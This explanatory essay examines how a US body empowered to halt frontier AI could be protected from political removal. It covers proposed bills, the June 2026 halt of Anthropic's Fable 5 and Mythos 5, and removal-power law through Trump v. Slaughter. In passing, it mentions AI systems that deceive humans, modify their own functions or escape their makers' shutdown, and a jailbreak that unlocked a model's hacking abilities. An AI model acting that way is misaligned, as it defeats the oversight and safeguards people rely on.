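# Political independence and protection from removal for a body empowered to halt frontier AI

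## What would a body that can halt frontier AI do, and how could it be shielded from politicians?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of their successors. A few companies build these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several proposals in the United States would give a public body the legal power to halt this work when a system becomes too dangerous, for instance because it could help someone design a biological weapon or because its makers could no longer shut it down. The people running such a body would have power over some of the most valuable companies in the world, and presidents would sometimes badly want them to decide differently. Lawyers and legislators therefore argue about whether the law can and should protect these people from dismissal, loss of funding and political instructions.

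A halt order is a binding decision that stops the training, release or use of an AI system. During training, a company runs an enormous number of calculations over text and other data, on thousands of chips, often for months. A halt during training prevents the system from being completed. A halt on release keeps a finished system inside the company, and a halt on use takes away something customers already rely on. Earlier orders depend more on forecasts of what the system will be able to do, while later orders have better evidence behind them but upset many more people.

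### Four acts, from threshold to enforcement

Someone must first set a threshold beyond which a system faces consequences. The simplest kind is based on the number of calculations used in training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders (an independent) and Representative Greg Casar (a Democrat) introduced in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. According to CongressDocket's summary, that bill would let the Secretary of Energy write a different definition, but only with the approval of Congress. That requirement matters because anyone who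 can change the threshold can exempt a company or bring it under the rules without examining its system.

The Sanders-Casar bill also sets a threshold based on what a system can do. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

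The second act is the finding, an official conclusion that a particular system has passed the threshold. If the threshold is a count of operations, this is mostly simple arithmetic using the number of chips, their speed and the running time. A capability threshold requires tests and judgement about what they show. One of the six traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, points out that people could argue for a long time over "greatly", and that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research. If that reading is right, the official in charge would have grounds to act against every leading company from the start, and the official's real power would be in choosing which company to act against first.

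A law can make the order to halt follow automatically from the finding, or it can leave the official a choice. An automatic order removes the official's discretion at this step but moves all the political pressure onto the finding. A law can also keep a system halted until someone permits it, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. Stan reports that the bill's pause would start at once and end when a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, after which any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A president who wanted to end the pause would therefore first have to staff the department and have it set those rules.

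The last step is enforcement. Hawley's bill would fine a developer that deploys a system without complying at least $1 million for each day of the violation, according to the text on Congress.wiki. At that minimum rate, a full year of defiance would cost $365 million, less than 0.04 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026. The Sanders-Casar bill is much harsher. Its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and gives the new agency the job of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. But federal prosecutors would have to bring the criminal cases, and they work in the Justice Department, under the President, so protecting the leaders of a halting body would not shield those prosecutions from politicians.

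### Two pressures in opposite directions

A politician may press such a body to let a valuable system through. In the United States in 2026, this pressure is open. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and described a race in which the country was well ahead of China, Roll Call reported. He has also called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax and said that he will not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News, in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. An official whom he could fire at will would have reason to fear dismissal for finding that an American system had crossed the line.

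The companies' own promises are a weak substitute for a body that can halt development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites three of them. Meta wrote that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar contend that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. They are advocates, but the incentive they describe is real, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on.

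The opposite danger is that a government stops a company it dislikes when it has no good grounds to do so, and there is a relevant case to examine.

### The order against Anthropic, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The legal basis was export control, the government's power to restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called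 the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order three days after the launch. Law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend writes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that Anthropic had already spent two months on a limited release and had briefed and consulted the government. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Officials told the company separately that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 runs on Mythos 5, and its safeguards are meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking and cyber defence abilities.

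Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked those abilities in only one specific instance, and that the same technique would probably get similar help from models the government had not acted against, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but Kahn reports that it asked for a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

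Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after an 18-day halt. In a post quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance of the models ending up in the wrong hands. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government acted after Anthropic had added more safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the following day.

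Some people suspect this was punishment because of the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal court blocked the measures. But security concerns could also explain the episode. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and Wilf-Townsend, who finds the episode troubling, grants that a government has clear reasons to worry about the wide release of tools for cyberattacks. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether this was a legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security.

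Nobody outside could tell, because of how the order was issued. No threshold had been published, and the government did not disclose its evidence for the finding. A single Cabinet secretary issued the order, against one company, under a law that Congress wrote for a different purpose. The company disputed the finding, but it had its own interests to protect.

This case supports only limited conclusions about removal, since the order might have been the same even if Lutnick had been fully protected from dismissal. Such protection guards an official against the President, but a company facing an arbitrary official needs a published standard, written reasons and recourse to a judge. With an independent body, the decision on whether Anthropic's product could stay on sale would not have been made by a Secretary in an administration already in a public fight with the company.

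### Who would control the proposed bodies

In 2023 the favoured answer in Congress was to make the regulator independent. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Senator Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that called for licences and for an "independent oversight body" to grant them. Wilf-Townsend recalls that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed that idea before Congress that year. In American usage an independent agency is a public body whose leaders the President may not dismiss at will or direct in individual decisions. It is typically a commission whose members serve fixed terms.

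More recent bills have mostly put the work inside the executive branch. Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the department. A House bill of June 2026, H.R. 9323, would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence under a Secretary appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. A more modest House draft from the same year would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by law within the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, and the center would write voluntary guidelines (Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*).

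The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest in the power it would give a regulator but does little to make that regulator independent. Companies would submit plans to a new cabinet-level agency before developing a system and would need its final approval before deploying the system to the public. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would provide what Sanders and Casar call "independent scientific and technical advice", but the agency would make the decisions. The sponsors' summary sets no conditions on choosing or dismissing the agency's head. Ordinarily, the President picks a Cabinet secretary, the Senate confirms the choice, and the President may dismiss the secretary at any time. Under that rule, Trump would have appointed the person who decides whether to approve the next American model and could replace them at any time.

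The sponsors rely instead on a permanent ban on superintelligence, set by Congress, so that no Secretary could license it. This narrows the room for political favours but leaves open who decides whether a given system is a superintelligence. The bill defines the term in part as exceeding human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, and a Secretary under pressure could keep finding that the latest system falls just short.

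Sanders had chosen a different structure three months earlier. His June 2026 bill would create a public fund holding shares in the largest AI companies and put it under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The President would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the fund's shares to block harmful company decisions. The body in the September bill would have a stronger power, to keep a system off the market, but a Secretary would run it rather than a commission. Neither bill is close to becoming law, and the September bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*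 (2026).

### The means of protection

Legislators who do want to shield a body from politicians have a fairly standard set of tools, most of them old.

A fixed term gives an official a set number of years in office, but on its own it does not stop a president from dismissing the official before it ends. If the term is renewable, an official who hopes for a second one also has a reason to please whoever grants it. On a board, the law can stagger the terms so that seats expire on different dates and no single election decides who fills all of them.

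The central protection is for-cause removal, which allows dismissal only on grounds set by law, such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (wrongdoing in office). Halting a system that the President wanted on the market is not one of these grounds. Under at-will removal, the alternative, the President can dismiss an official for any reason or none. For-cause removal often comes with a requirement of notice and a hearing, so the President must state the charges in advance and the official gets a chance to answer them. This slows removal and creates a record that a court can check. A determined president can still follow the procedure, and may present a dispute over a halt order as a complaint about, say, late reports.

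Party-balance rules cap the number of members from any one party, usually at a bare majority, such as three of five or four of seven. Minority members see the same papers as the majority and have good reason to object in public. These rules may be less useful than usual for AI, because party membership predicts little about a person's views on it. A board balanced by party could still consist entirely of people who would never order a halt. Fortune noted that the debate over AI rules has scrambled political alliances, and Sanders had just attended a conference on the subject alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser.

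Politicians can also control a body less visibly, through its budget. Most US agencies are funded by appropriations, laws that permit public money to be spent from a stated source for stated purposes, and Congress can cut this funding from one year to the next. A body with its own income, such as fees, can keep its testers and lawyers even after it has made enemies.

Freedom from direction means that nobody outside the body may tell it how to decide an individual case. It is different from protection from removal, though people often confuse the two. An official whom no one can dismiss may still have a legal duty to follow the President's instructions, and one who is free to decide cases as she sees fit may still be dismissed for her decisions.

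How long staggered terms keep a president from appointing a majority of a halting body depends on the number of seats and the length of the terms. If the body has seven seats and 14-year terms, like the Federal Reserve's board, one seat expires every two years. A president would fill two seats by expiry in a four-year term and need between six and eight years in office to appoint a majority of four. If the body has five seats and seven-year terms, like the Federal Trade Commission, and the terms are evenly spaced, a seat expires about every 17 months. Most presidents would then fill three seats, a majority, in one term, and a few would fill two. Early resignations would speed up turnover in both designs.

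If a president can remove members at will, the length of their terms no longer matters. He can clear every seat on the first day, whether the body has five members or seven. He may not need to, since dismissing one member shows the others that they could lose their jobs for ordering a halt. If he dismisses most of them and nominates no one, the body may lack a quorum, the number of members it needs in order to act. A body without a quorum can't stop companies that the law lets proceed until it objects, but companies that need its permission first can't proceed at all.

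The gentler figures hold only if the law forbids at-will removal and the courts uphold that law. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the order against Anthropic, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss a federal trade commissioner despite such a law. Wilf-Townsend thinks the decision rules out an independent federal AI agency.

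## How did US law come to allow protection from removal in 1935 and end it in 2026?

The law that Trump overrode when he dismissed a federal trade commissioner dates from 1914. It allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Congress later put the same or similar causes into the laws of dozens of other agencies. People have long disputed whether Congress may restrict removal in this way. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) review the whole history of that dispute in about 100 pages, and the justices disagree about almost every step.

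The law could change because the Constitution does not settle whether Congress may protect officials from removal by the President. Article II gives "the executive Power", the power to carry out the law, to a President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The President nominates senior officials, the Senate confirms them, and Congress creates the offices they fill. The only method of removal in the text is impeachment by Congress, and its drafters in 1787 did not discuss any other.

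Both sides therefore argue from inference. If officials who carry out the law are using the President's power, it seems to follow that he must be able to remove them. But Congress decides whether an office exists, and it would be odd if Congress could abolish the office but not set the terms on which someone holds it.

### The debate of 1789

When the first Congress created a Department of Foreign Affairs, it debated who could dismiss the department's head. The draft bill made him "removable by the President". Some members thought that the Senate, which had a say in appointments, must also consent to dismissals. Alexander Hamilton had taken that view in *The Federalist*, the essays he and two others wrote to defend the Constitution before the states ratified it. Other members thought Congress could choose any arrangement it liked. James Madison argued that controlling the people who execute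 the laws is an executive power by nature, and that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" a power the Constitution had given to the President.

Madison's side won. His allies first defended the words "removable by the President", then persuaded the House to delete them because they might suggest that Congress was granting the power. They added a clause saying who would keep the department's papers whenever the President removed its head. Congress did the same for the departments of War and the Treasury, and lawyers call the episode the Decision of 1789.

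The members clearly rejected a role for the Senate. It is much less clear that they also meant to stop Congress from ever limiting the grounds for dismissal, because no version of the bill mentioned such limits. The Congressional Research Service report *The President's Removal Power* (2026), published twelve days before the *Slaughter* ruling, found significant ambiguity in both what the Framers believed and what the first Congress had decided.

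### Myers and the postmaster of Portland

The Supreme Court first examined the question thoroughly in *Myers v. United States* in 1926. After the Civil War, a Congress at odds with President Andrew Johnson had passed the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss most officials. Congress repealed it in 1887, but a similar law for postmasters remained in force. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his pay.

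Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against Myers. He reasoned that no president can execute the laws alone, so a president must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Taft relied heavily on the Decision of 1789. Three justices dissented. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that because Congress could create and abolish the postmaster's job, it could also decide who had the power to remove him, according to Bailey's summary in *Myers v. US*.

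The case was only about whether the Senate could share in a dismissal, but Taft also wrote that the President's power to dismiss officials reached even the members of independent commissions. Lawyers call such a remark a dictum, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case and later courts need not follow it. Justice George Sutherland had joined Taft's opinion, including the dictum, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States 295 U.S. 602 (1935)*. Nine years later, he wrote the opinion that rejected the dictum.

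### Humphrey's Executor

William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman with close ties to the Northwest's lumber industry, joined the Federal Trade Commission in 1925. He once called the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". President Franklin Roosevelt, elected in 1932, wanted a commissioner with more sympathy for the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. He asked Humphrey to resign, and Humphrey refused. On 7 October 1933 Roosevelt dismissed him because they disagreed about policy, as Justia's *The Removal Power* recounts. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term, and Roosevelt's one-line letter gave none of the statute's three causes for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

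Roosevelt had good reason to expect a win, with *Myers* on the books for less than a decade. He lost unanimously.

Sutherland accepted that a president may dismiss a purely executive official, such as a postmaster, at will, but he put the commission in a different class. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" without defining them, and the commission filled in the details, which Sutherland called "quasi-legislative" work. It also heard charges against companies, which he called "quasi-judicial" work, wrote reports for Congress and, when courts asked, advised them on remedies in competition cases. He concluded that the commission exercised "no part of the executive power" and that its members answered to Congress and the courts. He also argued that Congress wanted commissioners who would judge impartially, and that officials who can be dismissed at will cannot be relied on to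 defy the person who can dismiss them.

The practical point is good and is still the main reason for wanting protection. The classification was weak from the start, because the commission chose which companies to charge, brought the charges and ordered the offenders to stop, which looks very much like carrying out the law. Sutherland's Court also didn't admit how much its position had changed. Robert Jackson, later Roosevelt's Attorney General, complained that the opinion made the President seem to have flouted the Constitution, when "the Court had simply changed its mind within the past ten years".

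Congress took the ruling as permission. Within weeks the House added removal protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, and later that year Congress reaffirmed it for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Congress had first used the three causes in 1887, for the commission that regulated railways, but now it had the Supreme Court's approval and went on to protect many more agencies.

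### How the reasoning wore away

The Court applied *Humphrey's Executor* to another commission only once, in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). The case concerned a member of the War Claims Commission, which decided compensation claims from Americans whom the enemy had imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. Although the statute did not mention removal, the justices unanimously held that the President could not dismiss a commissioner at will, because the job was to judge claims on their merits. But the commission only judged claims, so the ruling was of limited help to agencies that also write rules and sue companies.

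In other disputes, the Court defined executive power in ways that weakened Sutherland's categories. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it held that suing to enforce the law is a job for the executive. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it said that an agency writing rules under a statute is using executive power, even if the result looks like legislation. After these decisions it was hard to name much Federal Trade Commission work that was not executive.

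*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) tested whether Congress could protect an official whose work was clearly executive. The official was an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigates crimes by senior members of the President's own administration, and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a 7–1 majority, upheld the protection. He dropped Sutherland's rigid categories and asked whether the restriction interfered with the President's constitutional duties. He concluded that it did not, partly because the counsel had a narrow job and was an inferior officer, one who works under a more senior official. In a footnote he conceded that the trade commission's powers in 1935 would now count as executive, "at least to some degree".

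In 2026 both sides cited *Morrison* in their favor, with some reason. Rehnquist extended protection to a new kind of official, but he also abandoned the reasoning that had justified protecting commissioners. Anyone who rejected his looser test could then defend commissioners' protection only by appealing to the age of the 1935 precedent.

From 2010 onwards a majority of the justices did reject it. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* concerned a board that regulates auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause, although their statute contains no such rule. Two layers of protection therefore separated the board from the President. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the commissioners' protection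 in place.

Ten years later, the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). Congress had put the bureau, which polices mortgages, credit cards and other loans, under a single director who served a five-year term and could be removed only for the usual three causes. The Court ruled five to four that the president could remove the director at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such a director "has no boss, peers, or voters to report to". The Court also objected that the bureau's funding came from outside the annual appropriations.

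Roberts also made removal at will the general rule, with *Humphrey's Executor* and *Morrison* as the only two exceptions. *Humphrey's Executor* covered expert commissions, balanced by party, that did not wield substantial executive power, and *Morrison* covered inferior officers with limited duties. Kagan (2020), in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, objected that the Court had historically left most such choices to Congress and the President, acting through laws they both accept. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court also struck down removal protection for the single director of the agency that oversees the big mortgage-finance companies. Roberts had said the year before that this agency's authority was not comparable to the consumer bureau's, so more modest powers were apparently not enough to justify the protection.

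By this time, support for the president's removal power was no longer limited to one party. An article from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, observed that President Joe Biden had forcefully asserted a removal power associated with Republican administrations. The Court had said that the key factual claim in *Humphrey's Executor*, that the commission exercised no executive power, "has not withstood the test of time", but it had not overruled the case. In *Seila Law*, Roberts had even suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau by turning it into a commission.

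### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

Trump first nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, to the Federal Trade Commission in 2018, since the law allows no more than three of the five members to come from one party. When he returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March, before the Senate had confirmed a replacement for Khan, Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

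Slaughter's case tested *Humphrey's Executor* directly, because it involved the same agency, the same three legal grounds for removal and the same kind of dismissal as in 1933. She won in the lower courts, which had to follow that precedent. The Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case, then ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, starts from the Framers' choice of a single president. In 1787 most state governors could act only with the consent of a council. The Framers had seen how badly that worked, he argues, and wanted one person whom voters could blame. Other officials were to be the President's assistants. If they could use his power against his wishes, one person would no longer hold it, so removal at will is a "necessary corollary" of the design. He reads the Decision of 1789 as confirming this and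 cites many people who treated the matter as settled. When Andrew Jackson dismissed hundreds of officials for personal and partisan reasons, even Daniel Webster, his fierce opponent, conceded that he had the power to do so.

Roberts then argues that the commission exercises executive power, citing three things it does. It writes binding rules, such as rules on which business practices are "unfair or deceptive". It decides in its own proceedings whether a company has broken the law, and can order the company to comply, under threat of fines, before any court has looked at the case. It also sues companies in federal court, and won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon there in September 2025. An agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, Roberts writes, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". A body that could halt frontier AI would need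 some of these powers and might well need all of them.

This is the strongest part of the ruling. Neither Slaughter nor the dissenting justices claimed that today's commission exercises no executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, argued that the commission had much the same powers in 1935 and that the Court upheld the protection anyway. Her point about precedent is fair, but in making it she more or less admits that Sutherland described the commission wrongly.

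### Where the history is contested

The claim that Congress may not limit these officials' removal because they exercise executive power is much more open to dispute. Its best-known scholarly defenders are Bamzai and Prakash. In *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023), they use new material from the founding period to argue that people at the time understood executive power to include dismissing officials at pleasure, and that Congress and early presidents acted on that understanding. They also ask what would stop Congress from limiting the grounds for a pardon if it can limit the grounds for removing officials. Roberts makes the same comparison.

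Sotomayor answers that the pardon power is in the text of the Constitution and is supported by English history and unbroken American practice, while an unlimited removal power has none of this support. The English Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss officials, and she thinks it unlikely that the Framers silently gave a president more power than the king had. She cites concessions from scholars who broadly agree with the majority. Bamzai and Prakash acknowledge that Parliament could override the normal rule that officials served at the Crown's pleasure, and a 2006 article by Prakash concluded that the first Congress had not ruled out laws restricting the President's power to dismiss officials.

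For Roberts the distinction makes no difference. If the President can dismiss officials without permission from Congress, the power must come from the Constitution, and Congress can't limit a power that comes from the Constitution. This assumes that the Constitution could not have made removal at will a default that Congress can change, which is what Sotomayor thinks it did. *Must Administrative Officers Serve at the President's Pleasure* (2025), an essay published before the ruling, also challenges this assumption, arguing that executing the law means using the means that the law provides, in the way the law allows. On that view, Congress takes no power from a president by not authorising him to dismiss someone.

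The early examples are weak evidence for either side. In 1790 Congress created a commission to manage the national debt, made up of the Chief Justice, the Vice President and three Cabinet secretaries. Sotomayor counts it as partly independent because the President could not dismiss the first two from their main jobs. Roberts replies that the President could still have removed them from the commission, but Sotomayor notes that there is no evidence this ever happened. Roberts's answer is guesswork, but the commission is still a poor model for a body whose members the President cannot replace, because he could replace three of its five members at any time.

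They also disagree about *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall described an official with a five-year term as "not removable at the will of the executive". Roberts says that the official was a justice of the peace, who used judicial power. Both cite the same footnote by Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice and scholar, in support of their views. Story wrote that the vote of 1789 seemed to mean that Congress could not cut back the President's power, after raising the same question on the previous page.

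Sotomayor's argument from later history is stronger. From 1887 on, Congress repeatedly passed laws with removal protection, and more than a dozen presidents of both parties accepted them. Roberts answers that a practice can be both popular and unconstitutional. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let a single house of Congress cancel an executive decision, even though Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years. But the Court could point to explicit words in the Constitution about how Congress makes law. The Constitution has no such words about removal, so long practice ought to count for more.

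### Overruling the precedent

The Supreme Court normally follows its earlier decisions even when the current justices would have decided differently, a principle called *stare decisis*. Before overruling a decision, the Court considers how well it was reasoned, how well it fits with other decisions, whether courts can apply it and who has relied on it. Roberts found against *Humphrey's Executor* on every count. He wrote that the only part left was its observation that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the general rule, and added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

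Roberts has the stronger argument on reasoning and consistency, but the evidence favours the dissent on whether courts could apply the 1935 precedent. He quotes lower-court judges who disagreed about which agencies it covered, but nearly all of his examples are from the last two or three years. Disputes had been rare for decades before then, and Sotomayor blames most of the recent confusion on the Court's own interim orders in the dismissal cases.

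Sotomayor and Roberts argue about reliance from different premises. Congress gave these commissions enormous powers because it believed that no president would control them, and Sotomayor calls the ruling a "bait and switch". Roberts says this reliance does not count, because Congress was relying on *Humphrey's Executor* to take power that belonged to the President. That is true only if the case was wrongly decided, and *stare decisis* exists to protect some decisions that may have been wrong.

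The dissent also has a serious gap, because it sets no clear limit on Congress's power to restrict removal. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts ask only whether a restriction is reasonable. Roberts replies that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor points out that nothing of the sort happened in the 90 years when the law arguably allowed it, and says the courts could still step in if Congress interfered with, say, the President's conduct of a war. This is a reasonable prediction about how Congress behaves, but it doesn't give judges a rule to apply.

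### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but raised a concern in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. Congress had given agencies the power to enforce laws, write rules that work like laws, and judge disputes under them. Now that the commissioners answer to the President, all of those powers go to him as well.

He imagines a business out of favour with the president's party. It might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not if a second agency then banned its normal practices, a third tried it in-house, and it was prosecuted for a crime that a fourth had just defined. Congress handed over these powers by simple majorities but will find it hard to take them back, because a president will veto any bill that reclaims them and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

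Gorsuch wants the courts to step in, which they could do by enforcing the rule that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else and by requiring an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. He also wants judges and juries, instead of agencies, to decide more disputes. His argument matters for AI bills with or without removal protection. A statute that lets an official decide what counts as too dangerous, with little guidance from Congress, is the kind of law he would like the courts to examine more strictly.

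### What the Court left open

Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and he named some cases that the ruling does not decide. One is the Federal Reserve, because it may follow in the tradition of the early Banks of the United States, which no president fully controlled. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate ruling on the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, in her post while her case continues. Roberts also left open the case of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, that sit outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives federal judges tenure for life. Justice Clarence Thomas, who voted with the majority, did not join this part of the opinion.

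The majority did not discuss inferior officers. The precedents that allow Congress to protect some of them, *Morrison* and a case from 1886, still stand. But Roberts relied on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officials up to the President, and the government's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the logic of the government's position extends to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists whether Congress can still protect inferior officers among the main unsettled questions and notes that protections for ordinary civil servants may be in doubt too.

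Sotomayor thinks these exceptions show that the theory is inconsistent. If an agency that judges cases is using executive power, as Roberts says, why might the Tax Court be exempt? And if the founders thought some work should be free from political interference, why would that apply only to monetary policy? Roberts relies on history to explain the Federal Reserve exception, but he gives no general test for which other bodies' histories would qualify. He promised even less on the specialised courts, saying only that nobody had argued the point.

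The last possible exception is for bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts mentions Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, both chartered by Congress, and says Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. He cites the passage in *Buckley* that distinguishes suing people from investigating and informing. So an independent board that studied AI systems and reported to Congress might still be lawful, provided it could not order a company to do anything.

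## What happened to the officials dismissed in 2025?

President Trump began dismissing officials protected from removal without cause one week into his second term, seventeen months before the Supreme Court ruled that he could. On 12 February 2025, the acting Solicitor General wrote to Congress that the Justice Department considered that protection unconstitutional for members of regulatory commissions and would no longer defend it. Trump later dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) that no president since the 1950s, and perhaps not even then, had tried to remove a member of such a commission without a legitimate reason.

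The table lists the dismissals most relevant to a body with the power to halt AI. The last two officials listed had no for-cause protection, but both had just published something unwelcome.

| Body | Official | Dismissed in 2025 | Reason given | Lawsuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | Gwynne Wilcox | 27 January | Not acting in line with the administration's objectives | Won before a trial judge | Supreme Court stay in May 2025, lost on appeal in December |
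| Merit Systems Protection Board | Cathy Harris | 10 February | None | Won before a trial judge | Same as Wilcox |
| Federal Trade Commission | Rebecca Slaughter, Alvaro Bedoya | 18 March | Service "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities | Slaughter won in the lower courts, Bedoya resigned | Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in June 2026 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, Richard Trumka Jr. | Early May | None | Won before a trial judge | Supreme Court stay in July 2025 |
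| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Christopher Hanson | 13 June | None in the email | None known | Lost his seat |
| Copyright Office | Shira Perlmutter | 10 May | None | Lost before a trial judge, won an interim order on appeal | Still in office, appeal pending |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Erika McEntarfer | 1 August | Accused of rigging jobs figures | None known | Lost her post |

Most of the dismissal messages were curt. Hanson's said only that his position was "terminated effective immediately", as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports, and Perlmutter's used almost the same words. This fit the administration's legal theory that the president may dismiss officials at will and so needs no cause. Naming a cause would also have given a judge something to check, as it did when Trump accused Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve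 of mortgage fraud.

### The order of 18 February

Trump also set out to direct the officials he had not dismissed. Executive Order 14215, signed on 18 February 2025, requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. Presidents since Ronald Reagan had required this of ordinary departments but exempted independent agencies. Trump's order exempts only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, not its supervision of banks.

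The order also requires the budget director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and report to the President on how well they meet them. The director may adjust how an agency spends its money to fit the President's policies. The President and the Attorney General provide authoritative interpretations of the law for the executive branch, and no employee may take a different position on the government's behalf without their permission.

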